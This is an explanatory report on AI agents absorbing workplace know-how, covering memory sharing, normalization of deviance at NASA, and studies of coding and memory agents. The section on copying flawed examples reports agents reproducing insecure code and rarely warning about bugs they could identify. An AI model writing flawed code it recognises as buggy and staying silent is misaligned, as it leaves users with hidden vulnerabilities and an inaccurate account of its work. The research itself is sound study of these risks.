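Sundaresan's proposal, Hivemind, would let agents consult colleagues' records without interrupting anyone. Each employee's AI assistant keeps a memory of their work, including decisions and the reasons for them. Suppose Alice's assistant needs a way to connect two login systems, a problem Bob solved three months ago. Her assistant sends the question to his, which searches Bob's memory and returns an answer attributed to him. Bob has agreed beforehand which subjects Alice may ask about, and he can withdraw that permission. If his records don't cover the question, his assistant can suggest another colleague's assistant. A central server passes the encrypted messages along but stores none of the memories.

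This would make *c* very small, but it could also make *r* smaller. Bob could mention that he has since changed his mind, or ask why Alice wants to know, but with only his stored reasoning, Alice's assistant would have to check whether it still applied. The design also depends on colleagues having already agreed to share, so it would give a newcomer little help at first.

So far, Sundaresan has tested only whether the software works. A prototype passed nine checks on a single computer, using invented records for three people. In one check, it answered a question about a "compound registry" by finding records that another team had filed under "drug discovery". In others, it withheld private records and forwarded a question from one person's assistant to another's. No employees have used it, and nobody has compared it with an ordinary search or with asking a colleague.

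Hivemind could pass on Priya's promise to phone Calder's buyer only if she had mentioned it to her own assistant. Otherwise, Harrow's agent would have to ask her, and it would first need a reason to suspect she had made a promise.

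## Can agents pick up an organization's bad habits?

An agent that asks Harrow's sales desk how to date an order will learn whatever the desk does, including anything the desk shouldn't do. People pass on dangerous shortcuts the same way they pass on useful conventions, and a newcomer often can't tell them apart.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the best-known study of how such a habit forms. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas escaped past two rubber seals, called O-rings, in a booster rocket joint. NASA had known for years that the gas sometimes eroded the seals, but came to treat the erosion as acceptable. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a standard because earlier ones did no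 visible harm.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after insulating foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the same sequence of decisions before both accidents. The table compares that sequence with an invented case at Harrow, where inspectors are supposed to pressure-test every pump.

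| Step | Challenger's O-rings | Harrow |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Gas erodes a seal, which the design did not allow for | A rush order leaves without its pressure test |
| Justification | Engineers conclude that the joint can tolerate the damage | The factory manager notes that this model has never failed the test |
| Safe outcome | The shuttle returns | The customer doesn't complain |
| New baseline | Engineers treat some erosion as normal and judge the next case against it | Inspectors skip the test on repeat orders whenever they are busy |

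The sequence then starts again from the new baseline, so slightly worse damage becomes acceptable each time. After a January 1985 launch that followed three unusually cold nights, engineers found that gas had got past the first O-ring and reached the second. They decided that such cold was unlikely to recur and put off collecting data on temperature. A year later, on the eve of Challenger's launch, the forecast was cold and they had no test data on how that would affect the seals.

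Vaughan largely wrote this chapter of the board's report, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier book.

In *System Effects*, a later account of the Challenger and Columbia accidents, Vaughan stresses that NASA's staff believed they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed all the rules. Formal preflight reviews had repeatedly accepted the O-ring erosion on Challenger's boosters and those of earlier flights, so an agent that strictly obeyed NASA's official decisions would have accepted it too.

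Safe outcomes are poor evidence of safety when failures are rare. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before the Challenger accident. If the true risk had been one disaster in every 25 flights, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38% (0.96^24).

### Habits that nobody approved

Other bad habits develop without any official decision. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook, a US Army officer, examined how American fighter jets came to shoot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. He attributed the shootdown to "practical drift", the slow separation of practice from written procedure. Each unit adapts general rules to its own work, which usually does no harm while the units work separately. It becomes dangerous when they have to work together and each assumes the others still follow the written rules.

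Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand (2003) studied how newcomers get drawn into corruption. The University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual* gives their example of a pharmacy chain that lost money because Medicare, the US public health insurer, wrongly rejected about a tenth of its claims. An official decided to make up the loss by submitting every tenth claim twice. The practice continued after that official left, and the clerk who entered the duplicates did it as a routine part of the job, without knowing the reason.

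Ashforth and Anand call this institutionalization, one of three processes that keep corruption going. Another is rationalization, such as the official's argument that the pharmacy was taking only what Medicare owed it. The third is socialization, in which experienced colleagues show newcomers what to do, reward them for joining in and encourage them to blame any misgivings on their own naivety. Newcomers who still object may be ostracized until they leave.

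An AI agent that processes claims could easily end up in the clerk's position. It doesn't fear ostracism, but an unexplained instruction was enough to get the clerk to take part, without any social pressure.

### Why the rulebook is not a safe default

An agent cannot avoid these problems by always following written procedure, because many departures from it are sound. The Xerox technicians' rule about error codes and Harrow's four extra days are two examples.

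One useful test is how soon people would find out if the practice were wrong. If inspection started taking six days, Harrow would miss delivery dates within weeks and the sales desk would change the rule. But skipping a pressure test matters only when a pump is faulty, which is rare, so inspectors could skip it for years without seeing a bad result.

### Copying flawed examples

The strongest evidence that agents pick up bad practice comes from programming. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) chose 20 places in five real software projects where programmers had once made a memory-safety mistake, such as copying data without checking that it fits in the space reserved for it. They deleted the code at each place and made similar code elsewhere in the project safer in one version and less safe in another. They then asked agents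 to rewrite the deleted code from a short description, and ran the result on an input known to trigger the original flaw.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when the similar code was safer, and in 42% when that code was less safe. The gap averaged 35.4 percentage points across five agents. The newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also showed a gap. Instructions changed the size of the gap but did not remove it.

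| Added instruction | Gap, from the least to the most affected agent |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and code style | 39 to 55 points |
| Avoid copying bugs, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 points |

These tasks had no neutral version, so the gap combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones. A second experiment measured the two separately. Three agents wrote small web applications in a folder that was either empty or held up to five finished applications, which they did not need for the task. Flawed applications in the folder lowered the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The effect was much smaller when agents didn't need to read the existing code. Flaws that could not occur in the new application made little difference, which suggests that agents copy particular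 patterns rather than become careless in general.

When Sun and colleagues asked three agents whether their flawed code contained any bugs, the agents identified the actual bug 69.9% of the time, so most of their mistakes were not due to ignorance. When asked why they had written the code that way, they cited similar flawed code in 76.5% of cases. But they rarely warned about the bug unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 11.8% of its flawed programs and GPT-6 Astra for none.

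A company that wants its agents to fit in will probably tell them to follow local conventions, but that instruction widened the gap. In the web experiment, warning agents against copying bugs also reduced how much they gained from good examples.

### Repeating stored mistakes

An agent with memory can also copy its own past work. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave three agents starting sets of 100 to 180 worked examples and varied which of each agent's finished tasks were added to its set. One agent answered questions about hospital records, one predicted a safe path for a car, and one identified attacks on a computer network. For each new task, the software retrieved the most similar examples. The table shows success rates.

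| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, even when the stored answer was wrong. To measure the effect of these errors, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving tasks with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored answers with correct ones. When the agent had stored everything, the gap between the two runs grew over time, because the agent copied old errors into new answers and then stored those as well.

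Most of these results come from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Newer models may question a bad example more often, but in Xu and colleagues' 2026 calendar experiment, agents still followed outdated experience when current documentation contradicted it.

An agent may relearn a bad lesson after someone deletes it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a stored rule shapes an agent's actions, software records those actions, and a model later extracts the same rule from the records. Suppose Harrow deletes the lesson about offering partial shipments on every late order. The archive still contains 20 emails in which the agent made the offer, and a model could easily extract the same lesson from them later.

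Wang and colleagues propose keeping the records but discarding each lesson after one use. They tested this with three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. The method beat a memory of permanent lessons in all nine combinations of model and task, by 4.6 to 18.6 points. Their system also chose a different kind of guidance for each task, which could account for some of the gain. The records still contain the old actions, so an agent can still repeat an error from them.

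### Frequent behaviour and careless approval

An agent might also mistake a common practice for an approved one. If 80 of Harrow's last 100 repeat orders left without a pressure test, an agent that saw only the records might conclude that repeat orders don't need one. The closest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues' web experiment, in which agents told to follow the existing style copied more, both good and bad, as the number of neighbouring applications rose from one to five. But that could be because more examples gave the agents more chances to see a pattern. A proper test would keep the number of examples the same and vary whether anyone had approved them.

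The *NormGym* experiment suggests the opposite, since its models learned very little from what other characters did. One difference is that an agent can directly reuse a programmer's code, while the models in *NormGym* had to work out a rule from characters' movements. If this difference matters, agents should be most likely to copy bad habits found in templates, old emails or completed forms.

Careless approvals are a further risk. If Priya approves 30 drafts late on a Friday without reading them, the software may store 30 successes. Xiong and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this risk, because the language model that approved tasks for storage in their study made mistakes. The driving agent did worse with the model's approvals than with no new memories, but the hospital agent did much better. When the same model also chose which memories to delete for performing badly, the network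 agent's success rate fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

None of this involved real people approving work. A tired person's mistakes may do more harm than a model's if they are all of the same kind, because someone who skims will approve anything that looks normal, including every departure from the rules that the office has got used to.

### Recording exceptions

A company can ask staff to record why they made an exception, so that an agent doesn't mistake it for a rule. Harrow's record might read:

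> Order 4471 shipped without a pressure test because the test rig was broken. The standard is to test every pump, and the factory manager approved an exception for this order only.

Recording the reason for an exception is not enough. NASA engineers wrote a justification for flying with damaged seals, and it became a precedent. The line that restates the original standard may matter more than the reason. NASA examined each incident separately and compared it with what it had already accepted. Its reviews didn't compare the accumulated exceptions with the original rule, but an agent could easily do so by counting all the exceptions since January.

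Expiry dates would force somebody to reconsider each exception, because the agent would go back to the written procedure unless a manager renewed it. But renewal can become routine too. After a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster in October 2002, NASA's managers postponed the deadline for fixing the problem until after the next launch, and then until after the following one, which was Columbia's last. An expiry date can also remove a useful rule. If the four-day rule lapsed while the sales manager was on holiday, the agent would start quoting the wrong dates again.

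Harrow could also label each item in an agent's memory as observed or authorized, with the name of whoever authorized it. This would stop an agent from treating 80 skipped tests as permission. Labels would not have helped at NASA, where managers had authorized the dangerous practice. And an agent limited to authorized practice would lose most of what it had learned from the sales desk. A reasonable compromise is to let agents follow observed practice where mistakes show up quickly and do little harm, and to require a named person's approval where mistakes are rare but serious.

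### A reviewer with no history

A newcomer may see a problem that insiders have stopped noticing but struggle to get them to act on it. In a 2004 laboratory experiment by Hoon-Seok Choi and John Levine, teams were more willing to adopt a newcomer's suggested strategy after failing than after succeeding. A team with a normalized bad habit has usually had a run of successes, so it may be less open to such suggestions. Structured onboarding may also leave newcomers less inclined to suggest changes, as in Ashforth and Saks's survey.

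A company can get an outsider's view at any time by starting an agent with its memory cleared. Harrow could give the agent the written inspection procedure and a year of records, without any lessons or past approvals, and ask it to list every place where the records depart from the procedure. Someone who knows the work would still have to separate the sensible adaptations from the dangerous ones, and that person is probably used to all of them.

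Asking an agent to look for mistakes may matter more than giving it a fresh start. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the agents that found their own bugs still had the whole conversation in which they had written them. But the researchers asked only about flawed code, so the result doesn't show how often agents would raise false alarms. A missing safety check in software is also a well-known kind of mistake, which a model's general training covers better than it covers Harrow's pumps.

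Outsiders also depend on what insiders tell them. NASA had an external safety panel, but it inspected infrequently. Vaughan found that problems reached safety staff only if engineers had already classed them as serious. Harrow's reviewing agent would have the same difficulty if the inspection form had a single "passed" box that inspectors ticked whether or not they had run the pressure test.

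## What happens to an organization's know-how when agents replace experienced staff?

If Harrow's inspectors all retired, nobody could tell the reviewing agent what a tick in the "passed" box had meant. Management researchers call this kind of loss organizational forgetting. An organization loses the ability to do something because people leave, move to other jobs or stop practising.

*Remembrance of things past?* (de Holan and Phillips, 2004) develops a theory of such forgetting from case studies of international business alliances. *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, a related article they wrote with Thomas Lawrence in MIT Sloan Management Review, divides forgetting into four types. The examples in the table are invented.

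| | Established knowledge | New knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Lost by accident | Memory decay: nobody at Harrow remembers why the sales desk adds four days | Failure to capture: Priya works out what a new buyer wants, then leaves before telling anyone |
| Dropped on purpose | Unlearning: Harrow stops its inspectors skipping the pressure test | Avoiding bad habits: Harrow keeps a partner's careless paperwork from spreading to its own staff |

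Losing experienced staff can help a company if what they know includes dangerous shortcuts, but a company that replaces them with agents can't choose which knowledge it loses.

### How fast a factory forgets

The best measurements come from Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting*, a working paper for an article published in 2000, which examined the labour that went into each of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Factories usually get faster with practice, and at first Lockheed did. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours per plane then rose to a second peak in 1980.

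Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. The company laid workers off when orders fell and often couldn't rehire them when orders recovered. A union agreement made the disruption worse by letting senior workers claim vacancies and displace junior colleagues, so one opening could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar jobs.

Benkard modelled experience as a stock that production adds to and time wears away:

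experience next month = 0.96 × experience this month + planes built this month

With 96% of experience retained each month, only 61% of what a factory had at the start of a year was left at the end. Benkard also estimated that doubling the stock of experience would cut labour per plane by 35 to 40%. Other things being equal, a factory that stopped work for a year would therefore need roughly 36 to 43% more labour for its next plane.

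Forgetting explained only part of the rise. Lockheed also introduced a shorter version of the plane in 1978, and experience with one version was only about 70% useful for the other. A strike in 1977 did not account for the rise. Benkard couldn't tell how much knowledge was lost because workers forgot it and how much because they left. The 61% figure comes from one factory with unusually high turnover, so it shouldn't be used to predict the rate in an office.

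Written records may not be enough to recover lost skill. Mackenzie and Spinardi summarized their research on nuclear weapons designers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995). The spy Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet physicists needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer, although several British scientists had worked on the American project.

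Much of the Soviet effort went into producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so the delay is only a loose measure of missing skill. Mackenzie and Spinardi also accept that someone could build a crude bomb fairly quickly. Their account of American weapons laboratories is a closer parallel with AI agents. Designers there relied on computer programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that these did not remove the need for human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and that number was falling as they retired.

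### Experts leave

Several companies have announced that AI would replace staff and then hired people again, but few of these cases clearly show a loss of know-how.

The closest example is Ford, which over three years hired 350 veteran engineers to train junior colleagues and reprogram AI tools that weren't working well. Its vice president of hardware engineering, Charles Poon, admitted that the company had mistakenly expected AI to produce a high-quality product from its design requirements alone, according to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*. Those requirements describe the car as its designers imagine it, while the veterans knew from earlier models which parts tended to fail. They now run compulsory weekly reviews to look for weak points before a design reaches the factory.

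Ford rose from 10th to first among mainstream brands in the 2026 J.D. Power survey of new-car quality. The headline of The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) oversimplifies what happened. Many of the 350 had worked at Ford before, but others came from suppliers, and Ford's executives did not say that it had dismissed any of them because of AI. Ford still credits AI with part of the improvement. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Ford has more than 1,000 cameras checking connections on assembly lines in 33 plants. Ford remains the most recalled carmaker in the United States, though the recalls mostly concern cars it designed years ago.

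In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank in Australia announced that a voice bot would replace 45 customer service staff. The following month it reversed the decision and called it an error, Information Age reported. The staff's union, the Finance Sector Union, described rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders answering phones in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. If that account is right, the bank discovered that it had misjudged how much work there was, not that the 45 staff had knowledge the bot lacked.

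The payments company Klarna is another popular example, but it disputes that it changed course. According to Forkast, Klarna says that its AI assistant still does the work of more than 800 people and that its new human staff are part of a trial of premium support.

Rehiring is not new either. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) describes an analysis of 142 companies by the workforce data firm Visier, which found that about 5.3% of laid-off employees eventually returned to the same employer. The rate had been fairly stable since 2018 but had risen recently, and the data could not show why. The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will hire people for similar work under different titles. It also thinks the wider economy influenced most of the recent cuts, so some of this hiring would probably happen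 anyway.

Rehiring figures can also leave out the most serious losses. A company that doesn't realize what its former staff knew has no reason to call them back, and some of them will have retired or joined a competitor.

### The people who stay get less practice

Most companies that use agents keep some experienced staff to check the work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why this kind of arrangement can undermine itself. The paper discussed chemical plants and similar factories, where a computer ran the process and a human operator took over when something went wrong.

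An experienced plant operator who spends months watching a screen loses the fine timing that manual control requires. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Yet the operator takes over only when the plant is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual. Operators also need time to get a feel for the plant's current state. When they controlled it by hand, some came in up to half an hour before their shift to do this.

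Bainbridge cites research showing that even motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human help, may require the most spending on human training.

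A 2025 medical study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues offers some evidence of this kind of decline. It covered four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies, but where doctors still did some examinations without it. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The 19 doctors were experienced, and the comparison covered only the three months before and after the introduction, so any loss of skill would have been quick.

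But the researchers did not assign patients at random to the two periods, and the clinics did many more colonoscopies after they introduced AI, so doctors' tiredness or a different mix of patients could explain part of the drop. The study also measured a perceptual skill, spotting growths on a moving image, and an account manager's knowledge of a customer may fade more slowly or differently.

Staff may also learn little from the unfamiliar work they take on with AI. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a trial with Boston Consulting Group consultants, most of whom could barely code. Each attempted two of three data science tasks. Half had GPT-4 and brief training in it, and the other half had training in using ordinary websites.

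| Task | Advantage of the group with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Writing code to clean data | 49 percentage points |
| Understanding statistics | 20 points |
| Building a predictive model | 18 points |

On the coding task, the GPT-4 group came close to the firm's own data scientists, who worked without AI. All the consultants then answered five technical questions without AI, and the two groups did equally well.

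Consultants who used AI did better work but did not gain better knowledge. Those who used a search engine hadn't learned more either, so the result doesn't show that AI prevented learning. Five questions after about three hours' work would also miss small gains. The GPT-4 group trusted the tool more, rating its chance of solving problems it couldn't solve 5 to 10 points higher than the others did. The trial took place in spring 2024, with tasks chosen because GPT-4 couldn't do them alone. A current agent could probably complete all three tasks with little help, which would leave the consultant even less to practise.

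A 2026 experiment at Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, found that programmers learned less when they used an AI assistant. The 52 participants, mostly junior programmers, learned an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with the assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group had finished only slightly sooner, and the difference could have been chance. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score much better than those who only had it write the code. The quiz came straight after the task, so it is not known whether the gap would last.

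### Newcomers who never learn

Both of those experiments gave learners a task to do. In a workplace, a newcomer may not get the task at all.

Matthew Beane observed in operating theatres that surgical robots reduced trainees' hands-on practice, and published the results in 2019 as *Shadow Learning*. In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs another pair of hands, so a trainee takes part for hours. A surgical robot lets one surgeon control all the instruments from a console, without the trainee's help. Handing over the controls also slows the operation and adds risk for the patient. Many trainees therefore mostly watched, and qualified with little ability to operate the robot.

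A minority of surgical trainees became skilled in ways their hospitals didn't officially approve. They specialized in robotics early at the expense of general training, practised at length with simulators and videos, and sought out operations where they could work with little supervision. Trainees were in a similar position to the apprentice butchers whom a supermarket kept wrapping meat, except that some found a way to get the practice they needed. The robots did not make decisions, so a machine can deprive trainees of practice just by making their help unnecessary.

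AI agents are well suited to the simple, frequent tasks that offices have usually given to beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) studied records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that from late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

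Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the codified knowledge that graduates bring from their studies more easily than the tacit knowledge that comes with experience. If so, companies are keeping the people who have local knowledge and hiring fewer people who would have learned it from them.

The fall among young workers may have other causes, such as the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 or technology companies' excessive hiring during the pandemic. The researchers compared workers within the same firm, which rules out causes that affected all of a firm's staff equally, and they got similar results when they excluded technology firms. But a firm that needs to save money for any reason may stop recruiting, which affects the young most. In October 2025, Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption from AI in the US labour market as a whole, although a fall among one small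 age group could easily be too small to show up in those totals.

Some employers are instead increasing entry-level hiring. IBM has announced plans to triple its US entry-level hiring in 2026, Forkast reports, with jobs redesigned around analysis and problem-solving instead of routine tasks. It is still unclear whether people can learn to analyse a customer's problem without having handled routine ones.

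Employers could also find it harder to tell who is learning. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, a 2026 commentary in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that many professions promote people based on their early output, such as publications or legal briefs. When AI produces much of that output, it no longer indicates who understands the work. The commentary offers no data, but a fair example is the consultants who coded almost as well as data scientists yet knew no more than the control group.

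### Who corrects the agent?

An agent's stored notes go out of date, though they aren't gradually lost as Lockheed's experience was. Keeping them current takes people who know the work. About half the rules in XCON, Digital Equipment's program for checking computer orders, changed every year. If every rule were equally likely to change, only about a quarter of the rules in a file that nobody updated would still be correct after two years. Harrow's rules probably change more slowly.

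Suppose Priya leaves, the agent takes over most of her correspondence, and a junior colleague approves its drafts. The colleague has never spoken to the buyer at Calder Foods, so an overly apologetic draft looks fine to them. The agent then records the approval as a success.

Asking questions would not help much either. In the earlier example, a question about a delivery date cost £15 and was worth £90, because the answer would prevent a mistake nine times out of ten. If the people who knew the answer have left and a reply would now prevent the mistake only one time in ten, the question is worth £10. An agent that applied the rule correctly would stop asking, and Harrow would lose £100 on the average order of this kind with no sign that anything had changed.

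These problems can take years to appear. Bainbridge noted in 1983 that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations couldn't be expected to have the same skill. A company that adopts agents today still has experienced staff to review their work, so its early results may be better than its results after those people retire. Most trials of AI at work last weeks or months, which is too short to detect this.

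### The case that agents preserve knowledge

What an agent retains should be compared with what companies usually keep when someone leaves, which is often very little. Priya will retire one day whether or not Harrow uses agents. Without them, her successor would probably inherit a handover note and a large folder of emails. An agent that had worked with her for five years could have stored hundreds of exceptions and corrections, and her successor could ask it questions at any hour.

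Agents could be especially useful against the kind of forgetting Lockheed suffered. When a union rule or a reorganization moves ten people into new jobs, each could start with notes from the previous holder. Agents may also help newcomers learn faster, as the AI assistant did for customer-support workers, who kept some of the benefit when the software was down.

This argument is strong for facts and rules that people can put into words, but weaker for skills like building a bomb from Fuchs's description or judging how a particular buyer wants to hear bad news. It also depends on having an expert there to correct the agent's early mistakes and, later, someone who can tell when the stored knowledge no longer applies. Ford's veterans are doing both jobs, reprogramming the AI tools while they train the junior engineers. Ford would presumably have found fewer of these veterans if it had waited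 another ten years.

Nobody has followed a company long enough to compare the know-how its agents preserve with the know-how its staff stop learning. The result will probably depend on how the company uses the agents. Harrow could have trainees draft a delay notice before they see the agent's version, then ask the agent to explain the differences. The more successful programmers in Anthropic's experiment used their assistant in much the same way.

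Bainbridge suggested letting operators who were already skilled control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. At Harrow, account managers could write to their customers without the agent one morning a week. They would send fewer emails that morning, and a better agent would make it harder to persuade the sales manager that the time was well spent.
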